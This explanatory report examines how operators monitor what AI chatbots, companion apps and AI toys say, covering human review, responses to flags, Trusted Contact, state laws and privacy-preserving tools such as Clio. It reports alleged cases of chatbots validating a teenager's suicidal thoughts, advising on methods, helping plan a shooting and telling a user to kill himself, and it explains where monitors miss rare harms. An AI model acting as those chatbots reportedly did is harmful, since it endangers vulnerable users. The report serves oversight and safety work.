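Checking replies for safety matters more now that language models write them than it did in 2019, when assistants mostly gave scripted answers or read out search results.

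#### What changed

Apple and Google apologised and suspended human review of audio in 2019. Apple stopped keeping audio by default, asked users to opt in to grading, and let only its own employees listen. Google also made review opt-in and resumed it in 2020, according to Android Central's *Humans can review your Google assistant recordings again*. Amazon continued its reviews but let users opt out, according to Day's *Amazon Alexa users can opt out of human review*.

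The companies now have generative assistants, and their current policies all mention reviewing replies:

- **Google** goes furthest. Reviewers of its Gemini apps assess whether replies were "low quality, inaccurate or harmful", according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. For Gemini for Home, the version on its smart speakers, Google says that reviewers may read and annotate interactions to help with quality.
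- **Amazon** says that people review an "extremely small sample" of Alexa interactions, and that a reviewer may judge whether a reply was accurate, appropriate and properly personalised. *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy* presents this as a way to train Alexa, not as a search for harmful replies.
- **Apple** analyses both the request and Siri's reply, mainly for accuracy, if the user has opted in. The details are in Apple's *Improve Siri and Dictation & Privacy*. Without that consent, Apple has little to sample: it says in *Siri, Dictation & Privacy* that it can't access the requests that its new Siri AI handles on Apple's servers.

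Google's reviewers are therefore overseeing outputs, and Amazon's may be doing so in part. But in their descriptions, the companies don't say how many conversations reviewers read, how those conversations are chosen, or how many harmful replies the reviewers find, so an outsider can't use the formulas above to work out what the reviewers are likely to miss.

Children may be largely missing from these samples. On its smart speakers, Google locks the history-saving setting to "off" for young children and guests, and keeps their activity for up to 24 hours. This protects their privacy but leaves reviewers little time to find a harmful reply to a child.

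### When reviewers disagree

Two careful reviewers can read the same transcript and disagree about whether an AI companion is comforting a lonely user or encouraging dependence. Dobi and colleagues found that even the majority verdict of three human reviewers differed measurably from that of a single reviewer, and that inconsistent judgements often caused more of the day-to-day variation in their estimates than sampling error did. In that situation, reviewers need clearer rules rather than a larger sample.

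When harm is rare, simple agreement rates hide how much reviewers disagree about which conversations are harmful. Suppose two reviewers read the same 10,000 conversations and each marks 100 as harmful, but only 50 of those are the same. They have given the same verdict on 99% of the conversations, yet they agree on only a third of the 150 that at least one of them marked. Cohen's kappa, a measure that allows for agreement by chance, is about 0.5, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. An operator that reports 99% agreement between its reviewers should also report either kappa or the rate of agreement on conversations that at least one reviewer marked.

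Having a second reviewer read every conversation would double the cost. It is cheaper to have them read only the conversations that the first reviewer marks as harmful, plus a small random share of the rest. Disagreements between the two can go to someone with relevant training. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on how ChatGPT should respond to distress, according to *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). A small operator can't consult that many experts, but it can pay one child psychologist for a few hours a month.

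Operators can measure how much their reviewers miss by adding invented harmful conversations to the review queue. If reviewers catch 40 out of 50, their recall on such material is about 80%. These test cases also keep reviewers alert during weeks of harmless transcripts. Reviewers shouldn't know which conversations the monitor flagged, because knowing may influence their judgement.

### The strain on reviewers

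Reading a random sample of conversations is mostly boring, while reading flagged ones can be upsetting. Someone who reviews flagged conversations at a companion app may spend all day reading violent or sexual stories, most of them fiction, while watching for the rare user who is in danger. Alexa reviewers who heard something upsetting sometimes shared the experience in an internal chat room to relieve stress. The Siri contractor who spoke to The Guardian described discomfort at hearing private conversations, pressure to work as fast as possible, and high staff turnover.

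At Pinterest, a language model does most of the labelling, partly to spare people exposure to the worst material, and trained professionals with wellbeing support check its work. A smaller operator can mix flagged transcripts with random ones, limit the hours anyone spends on the worst material, and avoid targets that penalise reviewers for spending ten minutes on a difficult conversation. Mixing the transcripts should also improve accuracy, since reviewers who see only flagged ones can lose their sense of what an ordinary conversation looks like.

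### Users' objections to being read

Many users object to strangers reading or hearing their conversations, even to look for harm. Privacy International's *Hey Alexa, what do Amazon workers know about me?* quotes the researcher Florian Schaub, who said that people don't expect a human listener "in the intimacy of your home". Access can also extend well beyond the reviewers. About 30,000 Amazon workers could once open Alexa recordings, according to the FTC complaint described in Bloomberg Government's *Thirty Thousand Amazon Workers Could Access Alexa Data, FTC Says* (2023).

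Companies often point out, correctly, that they review only a tiny fraction of conversations, but that fraction is a poor guide to any one user's chance of being reviewed. If a company reviews 0.2% of requests at random, someone who makes one request a day has a 52% chance of having at least one reviewed within a year. For someone who makes ten requests a day, it is practically certain.

Other safeguards give more protection but have weaknesses. Google disconnects chats from users' accounts before sending them to outside reviewers, and Apple uses random identifiers that change several times an hour. But people mention names and addresses in conversation, and the Siri contractor thought it wouldn't be hard to identify some of them. Restricting the work to employees makes reviewers easier to vet and supervise but costs more than using contractors.

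When a user deletes a conversation, the reviewed copy may remain. Google keeps human-reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals. An operator could instead keep only the reviewer's verdict and an invented example of the fault.

Consent is the strongest safeguard, but it makes the sample less representative. A random sample of users who opted in represents only those users, and people who are ashamed of a conversation or in trouble at home may be less likely to opt in. Weighting can't fix this, because users who don't opt in have no chance of selection. Opt-in settings can also cover less data than users assume. MacRumors' *Apple Will Continue to Review Computer-Generated Siri Transcripts Regardless of Opt-In Status* (2019) reported that Apple continued to use computer-generated transcripts from all Siri users after it made audio review opt-in.

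Operators can reduce this conflict by asking users separately about human review for safety and for product improvement. Google partly does this, since users of its Gemini apps can refuse human review for improving its services, but not for protecting users and the public. For an AI toy, the fairest arrangement is probably to tell parents before they buy it that trained staff read a small random sample of conversations with names removed, and to let them refuse. The operator should then publish how many refuse, because finding no problems in the sample means much less if half the families have refused.

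## What happens after a conversation is flagged

Flagging a conversation protects nobody until software or a person responds, and companies don't always promise that a person will. OpenAI's published policy is that its team "may review flagged content", according to *AB 1988* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a Californian bill. An operator therefore has to decide in advance what each kind of flag should trigger, how quickly, and who makes the decision.

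### Six responses and what their errors cost

The table runs from the least intrusive response to the most intrusive.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a missed alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Block or replace the reply | a dull or puzzling answer | the user hears the harmful reply |
| Show a helpline | a message the user doesn't need | someone in crisis doesn't get the number |
| Pause the chat | the user loses company or help, perhaps for hours | a conversation that is making things worse continues |
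| Send it to a human | a few minutes of staff time, and a stranger reads a private conversation | nobody at the company learns of the danger |
| Tell a parent or chosen contact | fright, a family row, lost trust | the people best placed to help don't know |
| Call the authorities | police visit someone who was writing a story | a death that somebody might have prevented |

The hypothetical product produces about 1,000 false flags a day and fewer than three correct ones, so a person should approve any message to a family or the police. The operator can let software change replies and show helplines immediately, but users who get a helpline message after every sad song lyric will stop reading them. Even with human approval, if reviewers wrongly confirmed just 1% of the false flags, the operator would needlessly alarm ten families a day, compared with about three that had reason to worry.

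Replacing a blocked reply with a flat refusal can frustrate teenagers or make them curious enough to look elsewhere, according to the parents and psychology experts whom Yu, Cao and colleagues interviewed for *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025). The interviewees preferred "soft stops", in which a character finds a reason within the story to leave the bedroom. But a smooth change of subject hides the fault, and a child who never sees the bad reply can't report it, so the operator should log every blocked reply and count it as a failure of the model.

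The effect of pausing a flagged conversation is harder to judge. The Californian bill (GovBuddy, *AB 1988*, 2026) cites crisis counselling research in which interrupting a spiral of dark thoughts made people less impulsive. But a lonely person whose AI companion stops replying at 3 a.m. may feel abandoned, or may learn to avoid the words that triggered the pause. If the pause lasts until an employee has read the conversation, an app with no safety staff could leave that person waiting until morning.

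Referring the user to a helpline doesn't work for an AI toy, because a four-year-old can't ring one. The toy can only change the subject while the operator tells a parent. If the child has said that a parent hits them, alerting that parent could put the child in more danger, so a trained person has to decide whether to contact child protection services instead.

### OpenAI's Trusted Contact

In May 2026 OpenAI began offering adult users of ChatGPT a way to have someone they know alerted if they seem to be in danger of harming themselves. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the steps:

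1. The user opts in by naming one adult, such as a friend, relative or caregiver. That person has a week to accept, and the feature stays off until they do.
2. Software monitors the user's conversations for talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern.
3. If the software detects such talk, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact. It encourages the user to get in touch with that person first, and suggests ways to begin.
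4. A small team of specially trained people reviews the situation. OpenAI aims to finish this in under an hour.
5. If the reviewers think the concern may be serious, the contact gets a short message by email, text or app. It mentions that self-harm came up in a potentially concerning way, asks the contact to check in, and links to expert guidance. It includes no transcript or details of the chat.

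A person reviews each case before any message goes to the contact, which avoids the worst false alarms. Users also choose who receives the message, which a teenager with a frightening parent can't do. But the feature only helps people who prepare for a crisis and have somebody to name. The software warns the user before any human has checked the flag, so a false alarm still reaches the user even if reviewers dismiss it minutes later. Users can remove their contact at any time, but it is unclear from the announcement whether doing so after the warning would stop the alert.

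Trusted Contact also monitors the user's behavior rather than ChatGPT's. If ChatGPT had encouraged someone to self-harm, the message to the contact would not mention it. Reviewers could pass the bad reply to the people who train the model, but the announcement doesn't mention this.

OpenAI's announcement includes a target for review times but not the actual times, the share of real crises that the software catches, the share of flags that reviewers dismiss, or the number of reviewers. These figures matter because the workload could be very large. The committee's analysis cites OpenAI data suggesting that about 560,000 users a week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the software flagged one conversation for each of them, and each took three minutes to review, the reading would take 28,000 hours a week. At 30 hours per reviewer, that is about 930 people. A small team can presumably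 keep up only because few users have opted in or because the software sends reviewers very few conversations.

A one-hour target is hard to meet even for a much smaller product. Suppose the operator of the hypothetical product keeps three reviewers on duty around the clock, which takes about 13 full-time employees. If each reads for 45 minutes of every hour, the team can review 45 flags an hour, or 1,080 a day, slightly more than the 1,000 the monitor raises. But if a third of those flags arrive between 8 p.m. and midnight, the team receives 333 in that time and reviews only 180. The last flag to arrive then has about 150 ahead of it and waits nearly three and a half hours. Reviewing the highest-scoring flags first would shorten the wait for those flags. Anyone judging such a service should ask for its slowest review times as well as its average.

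### What parents get to know

Trusted Contact builds on an earlier ChatGPT feature that alerts parents to signs of acute distress on a teenager's account. The alerts work only if the parent and teenager have linked their accounts, so they don't cover a teenager who signs up alone or claims to be an adult.

Companion apps have offered parents less. In 2025 Character.AI introduced a weekly email listing the time a teenager spent in the app and the characters they talked to most. It left out the content of the chats, so a parent couldn't learn from it that their teenager was discussing suicide every night. Apps that officially admit only adults have no parent to alert, though eSafety's survey in Australia found that children use them anyway. Some of these apps didn't even direct users to help when their software detected self-harm.

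It isn't obvious how much parents should be told. In 2025, Yu and colleagues interviewed eight parents and 13 people with a background in developmental psychology in the United States, and had them read excerpts from real Character.AI chats by users aged 13 to 21. Both groups wanted parents to be told about a suicidal crisis. Many of the parents also wanted alerts about sex, drugs, bullying and disturbing role-play, and one wanted to be told about even the most minor conversation. The experts preferred to involve parents only in cases such as suicidal thoughts or repeated self-harm, and otherwise to offer hotlines and professional support. They feared that teenagers wouldn't confide in a product that reported on them, and that some parents would overreact.

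The parents tended to treat a single mention of self-harm as an emergency, while the experts looked at whether such mentions recurred or grew worse. A monitor that followed the parents' approach could raise an alarm after one message, but it would frighten many families needlessly. Following the experts' approach would mean fewer alerts, but the operator would have to store scores from a teenager's earlier conversations, which creates a privacy risk.

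Parents and experts agreed that an alert should explain what happened and how to talk about it, without including the raw transcript. Trusted Contact's message offers guidance but much less context than these parents wanted. The sample is small, however, and the interviews didn't include teenagers, who would be affected by the alerts.

### Lawsuits over warnings that led nowhere

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that over several months ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from turning to his family and advised him on methods. They also allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, scoring 181 of them above 50% and 23 above 90%, and that the company never stepped in. If those figures are right, a 90% threshold would have spared reviewers most false alarms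 and still sent them 23 of his messages.

OpenAI denied responsibility in its November 2025 answer to the complaint. The company said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had violated its terms of use by getting around its safeguards, and that his suicidal thoughts had begun long before he used the product. Both accounts of the flags could be true, because the software may have suggested help more than 100 times without ever moving on to a stronger response. The number of flags can't show whether a human reviewer could have prevented Adam's death.

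In a later case, OpenAI banned an account after its software flagged the user's posts about gun violence, but it did not alert the Canadian police. Eight months later, in February 2026, the 18-year-old user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, court filings allege that ChatGPT validated the user's violent ideas and helped plan the attack. OpenAI has said that when it banned the account, it saw no credible or imminent plan that would have led it to contact the police. After the shooting, it discovered that the user had opened another account.

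Banning someone doesn't make them less dangerous, and it can prevent the company from seeing what they do next. But reporting every violent conversation would overwhelm the police with reports of fiction. In the role-play study by Deng and colleagues, about 100 people produced, in one week, more than 1,600 exchanges that were flagged for violence. A reviewer who is unsure could watch the account more closely, look for other accounts that belong to the same person, and ask a colleague with relevant training before deciding whether to contact the police.

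Companies sometimes read a warning and still don't change the product. In January 2025, Al Nowatzki, a podcast host, reported that an AI girlfriend on the companion app Nomi had told him to kill himself. According to the committee's analysis, a representative replied that the company did not want to "censor" the bot.

Few of these disputes have led to public findings about what a company's monitors detected. Sewell Setzer's family settled its lawsuit over Character.AI in January 2026. In October, eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults in violation of consumer protection laws (ABC News, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026).

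### What companion chatbot laws require

By the end of July 2026, 16 US states had passed chatbot laws, according to JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study for Virginia's legislature. Some requirements in these laws concern what the user says, such as offering a helpline when someone mentions suicide. Others concern what the product says, such as not claiming to be human. An operator that checks only users' messages can offer the helpline but can't tell whether its product claims to be human.

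| Law | Response to what the user says | Limits on what the product says |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 (2025) | refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service | have a protocol to prevent suicide and self-harm content |
| New York's 2025 law | detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services | remind users that they aren't talking to a human |
| California's Adam's Law (from July 2027) | in a crisis, alert a child's parent or offer a direct link to a helpline | take reasonable measures against 14 kinds of output to children |
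| New York's 2026 law (from January 2027) | left to the 2025 law | 12 categories of banned features for children |

The 2025 California and New York laws require little of operators once software has detected a crisis. Under both, an operator can meet the duty to respond with an automatic message. OpenAI says ChatGPT gave Adam Raine more than 100 such messages. California's law, SB 243, also requires operators to publish their crisis protocol and, from July 2027, to report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. New York's law requires operators to remind users that they are talking to an AI at least once a day and in chats that last more than three hours, according to the New York State Senate.

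#### Adam's Law

California's legislature named its next law after Adam, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2026. The law, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), covers users under 18. An operator that determines there is a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm must either notify the parent, if the accounts are linked and the notice wouldn't put the child in serious danger, or give the child a quick way to connect to a crisis line. An operator can therefore comply without telling any adult the child knows. A stricter earlier draft required operators to notify linked parents within 12 hours if the account showed a substantial risk of harm, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026).

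The duty also depends on the operator determining that a child is in danger, which a company that never looks closely at its flags may never do. The law partly addresses this by requiring a documented crisis protocol and independent audits, the first of them due by 2029 for chatbots already on the market. But operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from audits until 2032, an exemption that probably covers most makers of AI toys and companion apps.

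Adam's Law also requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging self-harm or disordered eating, expressing romantic interest in a child, flattering a child excessively, or suggesting that the child hide their use of it. Operators must give outsiders a way to report incidents directly. A child who suffers actual harm because an operator failed to take reasonable measures can sue, and public prosecutors can seek up to $15,000 per affected child for an intentional violation.

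An operator must keep the relevant records for at least three years if it has alerted a parent to a threat, or if it knows that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of the conversations. The 180 days suggested earlier for flagged conversations is too short for these cases, so the operator needs a way to exempt individual records from automatic deletion.

#### New York's ban on unsafe features

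New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a law on 28 October 2026 that deals mainly with what chatbots say to children. Among other things, it forbids outputs that suggest the AI is human, imply a personal relationship with the user, present the AI's supposed opinions or flatter the child, according to a summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that the attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and will run a portal for complaints.

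These rules give operators a strong reason to monitor outputs, because a friendly chatbot could break them in almost any conversation. But the rules are vague, and Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, told LaCasse that it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. A monitor's designers need to settle that before they can decide what it should flag, including whether praise such as "Well done, you counted to ten" is flattery or ordinary politeness.

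California's definition of a companion chatbot excludes a voice-activated speaker that doesn't sustain a relationship over time and is unlikely to provoke an emotional response. A smart speaker that sets timers is therefore not a companion chatbot, but a toy bear that remembers a child and calls itself a friend probably is.

#### The bill that required a human reader

Neither of the California laws explicitly requires a person to read a flagged conversation. AB 1988, introduced by Assembly Member Gail Pellerin in February 2026, would have required this. After a user's first credible statement of intent to harm themselves or others, the chatbot would have had to show a warning and crisis line details. After a second such statement within 72 hours, it would have had to stop responding until a human moderator had read the statement in context, decided what to do under the operator's published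 policy and recorded the reasons. Pellerin's original version had a fixed 20-minute pause and no human review, which would have been much cheaper and worked at any hour.

Didi Hirsch Mental Health Services sponsored the bill. The California Broadband & Video Association opposed it, arguing that it defined companion chatbots too broadly. The bill passed the Assembly, but all three of its scheduled Senate hearings were cancelled at Pellerin's request, the last on 26 June 2026, according to GovBuddy. The legislature finished its regular business for the two-year session at the end of August, so the bill appears to be dead.

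## Monitoring conversations the operator cannot read

A moderator can read a flagged conversation only if the company can open it. Some products deliberately keep conversations from human reviewers by running the model on the user's device, encrypting conversations end to end, processing them inside sealed server hardware, or using a model provider that stores nothing. A company can call any of these designs private, but they differ in who they prevent from reading the conversation.

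### Who can't read what

If the model runs in the user's home, no company receives the conversation. Few AI toys on sale seem to work this way, and Common Sense Media describes AI toys as products that connect to the internet. One exception is OpenToys, a free design for people who build their own toys. The toy contains a small chip, and the language model runs on an Apple computer on the same home network. The owner chooses the model, which won't change without the owner's knowledge, according to *The Easy Way to Build Interactive AI Toys for Your Kids*. If the model says something unwelcome, only the household can find out. Large companies use the same approach for narrower jobs. For example, Android's SafetyCore service helps phones detect unwanted content without sending it to Google.

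With end-to-end encryption, only the two ends of a conversation hold the keys, so the companies in between can't read the text they carry. When someone talks to an AI character, one of those ends is the model, which needs readable text to produce a reply. Proton's chatbot Lumo encrypts saved chats so that Proton's staff can't open them, but its servers still have to decrypt each message to answer it. Avoiding this requires running the model on the user's device or in sealed hardware.

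Sealed hardware, or a trusted execution environment, is a part of a server that even the server's owner isn't supposed to be able to see into. Before a phone sends anything, it checks a cryptographic fingerprint of the software running inside. Google says only the user, and not Google itself, can access data in its version, Private AI Compute. According to TechInformed, the Recorder app and Magic Cue suggestions on Pixel 10 phones use it. Apple makes a similar claim about requests its new Siri AI handles on Apple's servers. However, Gascón and Raykova (2026) write in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* that researchers regularly find ways around this protection, and the two expect more to be found.

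Zero data retention applies only to the model provider, and only after the provider has returned the reply. In 2026, Anthropic dropped its requirement for 30 days of retention less than three months after introducing it, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. For now, Anthropic lets eligible customers use the Fable models with zero retention "for their own internal business applications", which does not seem to cover a toy that talks to other people's children. A longer-term replacement will let customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control.

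Axios reports that OpenAI's alternative, Private Safety Processing, looks for patterns of misuse across related interactions and sends the company only a narrow safety signal. A signal built to catch misuse may miss a harmful reply to an innocent question.

| Design | The operator | The company running the model | The household |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model on the device | sees nothing | there is none | can read any history the device saves |
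| End-to-end encryption | can store the conversation but not read it | has the readable text while it replies, unless its hardware is sealed | can read the saved history |
| Sealed server hardware | can't read the text if its own app doesn't send it a copy | can't read the text that its machines process | can read any history the app saves |
| Provider that stores nothing | can read and keep everything | has the text while it replies, then keeps no copy | depends on the operator |

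### Checks, reports and tests

A classifier on a phone, like one on a server, can block a harmful reply before the user sees it. But it has to be small enough to run on the phone, which may make it less accurate.

Unlike a server, the device can also keep a long history without exposing it to a company. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, argue that some harm comes from the relationship as a whole. For example, relationships with AI companions have no natural endpoint, and some Replika users report guilt about "abandoning" their companion. The paper presents its causal claims as hypotheses, but if they are right, checking single replies would miss the problem. A phone could store a daily score for a year and detect a slow change, while an operator that deletes its logs after 30 days could not.

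The operator loses any knowledge of how well the check works. It can recover some of this if users choose to send in bad conversations. The app should attach whatever the operator needs to reproduce the fault, and it should show the user everything it is about to send. As with other complaints, the operator can't tell from these reports how common a fault is, and they depend on someone noticing the fault. A four-year-old won't send a report, so a toy of this kind needs to save transcripts where a parent can find them.

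Testing before release matters more when nobody can monitor conversations afterwards. A model that runs on the user's device stays the same as the one the operator tested until somebody updates it. Software simulating users could hold 150,000 test conversations, and if none were seriously harmful, the rule of three would put the rate of serious harm below 1 in 50,000 with 95% confidence. But that limit applies only to conversations like the ones in the test.

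In a recent pilot at Anthropic, outside researchers wrote questions for a language model to answer about real conversations, and first tried them on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories when applied to Claude users' conversations, which are less casual. "Because no one can read the underlying conversations, these errors are hard to catch", Anthropic writes.

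### Clio and its summaries

The researchers in that pilot were using Clio, which Anthropic has since renamed Anthropic Insights. It produces an overview of millions of conversations without showing any of them to the analyst. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the steps:

1. A language model summarises each conversation by answering set questions, such as what the user wants done. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
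2. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers, and then sorts them into groups.
3. The system drops any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A language model writes a title and a short description for each remaining group, again without private details.
5. Another model rates the descriptions for privacy and removes the groups that fail.
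6. The analyst sees the titles, descriptions and sizes of the groups, arranged from broad to narrow.

Tamkin and colleagues estimate that processing 100,000 conversations costs $48.81. At that price, processing all 200,000 of the hypothetical product's daily conversations would cost about $36,000 a year, compared with $97 million for human readers.

The researchers tested Clio's accuracy on 19,476 ordinary chats they had generated on known topics in 15 languages. Clio sorted the chats into 20 categories and placed 94% correctly. Accuracy fell to 84% on a second set of chats about worrying subjects, such as making illegal drugs. The researchers attribute part of the drop to overlapping categories and to the model's tendency to avoid such material.

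Both figures concern what a conversation was about. The questions that matter for overseeing outputs are about how the model behaved, and Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) acknowledges that the company has not published accuracy figures for those.

The privacy results look better. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the raw text contained private information, compared with 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final descriptions. A language model rated the text, and it was 98% accurate on a separate test. In 2026 Anthropic gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the pilot's published results, and the team identified nobody. But in *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) planted their own messages in a local copy of Clio and extracted medical details from invented chats. Anthropic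 considers such an attack possible but far too difficult to be worth the reward.

Clio hides conversations from analysts, but Anthropic keeps the originals on its servers, where a few authorised employees can open them. An operator that copied the method would still have a log that could leak.

#### How grouping hides rare harm

The hypothetical product produces about 120 seriously harmful conversations a month. Suppose 30 of them involve a toy explaining how to light a fire, and the system drops groups of fewer than 50. Even if the software groups all 30 together, the analyst never learns that the group existed.

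More likely, the software never forms such a group. In the log entry example, one reply out of 44 explained how to strike a match and the rest were about candles. A summary would probably mention candles, and the conversation would be grouped with hundreds of harmless ones under a title about birthdays. Anthropic estimates that about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover several topics, but each goes into only one group. Anthropic also merges some groups that are too small to release, so a rare harm can end up under a label that describes something else.

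Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is "not useful for identifying rare" patterns, even very serious ones. When Anthropic uses Clio for safety work, it switches off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. For research, it plans to raise the minimums substantially. Both choices are sensible, but each involves a trade-off, because a larger minimum makes it harder to identify a person and also to find an uncommon fault.

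An operator can reduce the problem by asking a direct question about every conversation, such as whether the product explained how to start a fire, and counting the answers. The question needs a "nothing wrong" option, because Anthropic warns that if a question assumes something is wrong, the model will find a fault, however small, in every conversation. Anthropic also advises against using the groups to estimate how common a harm is.

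Grouping conversations is better at revealing weaknesses in a monitor. Anthropic had a language model score conversations for how worrying they were, then compared each group's average score with the share its safety classifiers flagged. In a group about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes, the classifiers flagged only 31% of conversations, which suggested they were missing some worrying ones. The classifiers also wrongly flagged combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons. A companion app could use the same comparison to choose which conversations its reviewers should read, provided it stores conversations in a form the reviewers can open.

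#### Clients that don't appear

A toy maker that builds on Claude shouldn't assume Clio covers its product. The results in the Clio paper and the 2026 pilot both leave out business customers. Anthropic's safety runs include some of the traffic developers send to its models, but exclude certain accounts, such as those of trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements.

### Counting with noise

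Clio's privacy depends on language models following instructions. Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead, by limiting how much a published result can depend on any one person. Software meets the limit by adding random noise. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, give the standard definition, which compares the same calculation with and without one record:

P(result with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it) + δ

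The operator chooses ε, and a smaller value means more noise and more privacy. At ε = 1, adding one person's data can make any given result at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from a tiny allowance, δ. Someone who sees the result therefore can't tell with confidence whether the data included that person's conversation.

Google uses this method in its Recorder app, together with sealed hardware. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes how phones encrypt transcripts from users who have opted in and specify which programs may decrypt them. Inside the sealed hardware, a language model sorts the transcripts into topics, and Google receives only the noisy totals, at ε = 1. Google's developers can change the model's instructions at any time, so the operator of a companion app could use the same system to have a model check whether a reply had encouraged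 self-harm.

#### A rise from 4 to 400, and from 4 to 6

Suppose the hypothetical product counts its seriously harmful conversations this way, counting each user at most once a day, and the model inside the sealed hardware makes no mistakes. If the added noise follows a Laplace distribution, a common choice, the reported count will be within 3 ÷ ε of the true count 95% of the time.

| True count for the day | Reported count at ε = 1 a day | Reported count at ε = 1 for 30 days together |
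|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 to 7 | −86 to 94 |
| 6 | 3 to 9 | −84 to 96 |
| 400 | 397 to 403 | 310 to 490 |

A rise in the daily count from 4 to 400 is obvious in either column, but a rise from 4 to 6 is not, because a reported count of 5 is consistent with both. The last column is noisier because its guarantee covers the whole month. Repeated counts reveal more about the same person, so the operator has to divide ε among 30 daily counts. The operator could instead publish one monthly total at ε = 1, counting each user once. The total would then rise from roughly 120 to 180, but the operator might not notice for a month.

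A real monitor's mistakes obscure far more than the privacy noise does. With a recall of 70% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%, the monitor would flag about 1,003 conversations on a day with 4 harmful ones, 1,004 on a day with 6, and 1,278 on a day with 400. The daily number of false flags varies by chance by about 60 in either direction, which would hide the rise from 4 to 6 even without privacy noise, and even in a monthly total. Reviewers could separate the correct flags from the false ones in a readable log, but nobody can do this when the conversations are sealed in hardware.

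Low participation weakens the signal further. If a tenth of users opted in, the rise to 400 would add about 28 flags to a daily total of about 100, barely enough to stand out. A noisy count therefore works well for detecting a bad update that affects many users at once, but not for detecting isolated disasters.

#### Newer methods

Several researchers have tried to combine Clio's descriptions with this guarantee. Urania adds noise to the size of each group and skips any group whose noisy size is too small. It describes the remaining groups using only keywords from a fixed list, so no user's own wording can appear in a description. This also means a description can't mention fire if the list has no word for it.

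Google's method for discovering new topics holds back rare ones. In slides published by USENIX, the system appears to release the topics "reminder" and "business meeting" but not "alien encounter". The same rule would hold back the first few reports of a new kind of harm.

*SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to suggest categories that the private data were too sparse to reveal. An operator can similarly list in advance the harms it fears, which guarantees a count for each. The counts will still be noisy, and any harm that neither the operator nor the model has thought of will be missing.

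### Whether unreadable products are safer

Privacy advocates value these designs because they protect users from leaks, curious staff and the state. Brigham and colleagues list the exposure of highly sensitive data among the risks of companion apps, and a company with no readable log can't have an exposure like Bondu's. This argument is strong for a model that runs on the device and fairly strong for sealed hardware. It is weak for zero retention at the model provider, because the operator's own log can still leak.

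Protection from the state is less complete. A company can't hand over conversations that it can't read, but the police can seize a phone. Whoever writes the software that checks conversations on the phone can also change what it looks for and where it sends reports. Apple announced a plan in 2021 to check iPhone users' photos for known child abuse images before they reached its cloud storage, and dropped it the following year after privacy advocates objected. A check can block a reply and still leave the conversation private, but reporting the user to a company gives up much of the privacy that the design was meant to protect. Android's SafetyCore is due to take a middle course, with Google receiving only combined figures on how well its tools work.

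Safety advocates object that serious harm cannot be discovered in products whose conversations the operator cannot read. On-device checks partly address this, since they can stop a harmful reply even if no one reads it later. But at a recall of 70%, the hypothetical product's monitor would still miss about 438 seriously harmful conversations a year. The operator could not find out which ones it missed or why, though families might if the device saves its history.

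Readable logs would help little in finding the conversations that monitoring misses, because reviewers reading a random sample would rarely come across one. An operator that cannot read conversations loses more when it follows up flags and complaints, because no one can open the conversation to see what went wrong and whether anyone is in danger.

On-device checks are a poor substitute for a human reviewer. A phone could message a trusted contact without involving any company, but nobody would have reviewed the case first, and nearly all of the hypothetical monitor's flags are false alarms.

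A companion app whose operator can't read the conversations can be a reasonable choice for adults, who can read their own history and report a bad reply, if the company publishes its test results and its noisy counts. The case is much weaker for an AI toy, because a small child can't report anything. If the operator can't read the toy's conversations either, only the parents could notice a problem, so the toy should give them the transcripts.

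## Testing a product from outside

Anyone can check what a product says by buying one and talking to it, even if the operator reads none of its outputs. Most of what the public knows about AI toys comes from outside testers, people or organisations independent of the operator who do this and publish the results. They don't need the operator's logs or permission, but they choose the questions, which affects what their results mean.

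### How to run a test

The same procedure works for toys, voice assistants and companion apps, though an app is quicker to test because the tester can type.

1. **Buy the product as a customer would.** An ordinary shop and a private name prevent the company from sending a specially prepared unit. Murray and colleagues bought four toys for PIRG's 2025 report, at $97 to $199 each. One of them, the Robot MINI, couldn't stay connected to the internet for long enough to work.
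2. **Set up the profile of the user who could be harmed.** For a toy, this might be a five-year-old, with every other setting left as it came, since many parents won't change them. For a companion app, it might be a 13-year-old, or an adult who mentions living alone and sleeping badly.
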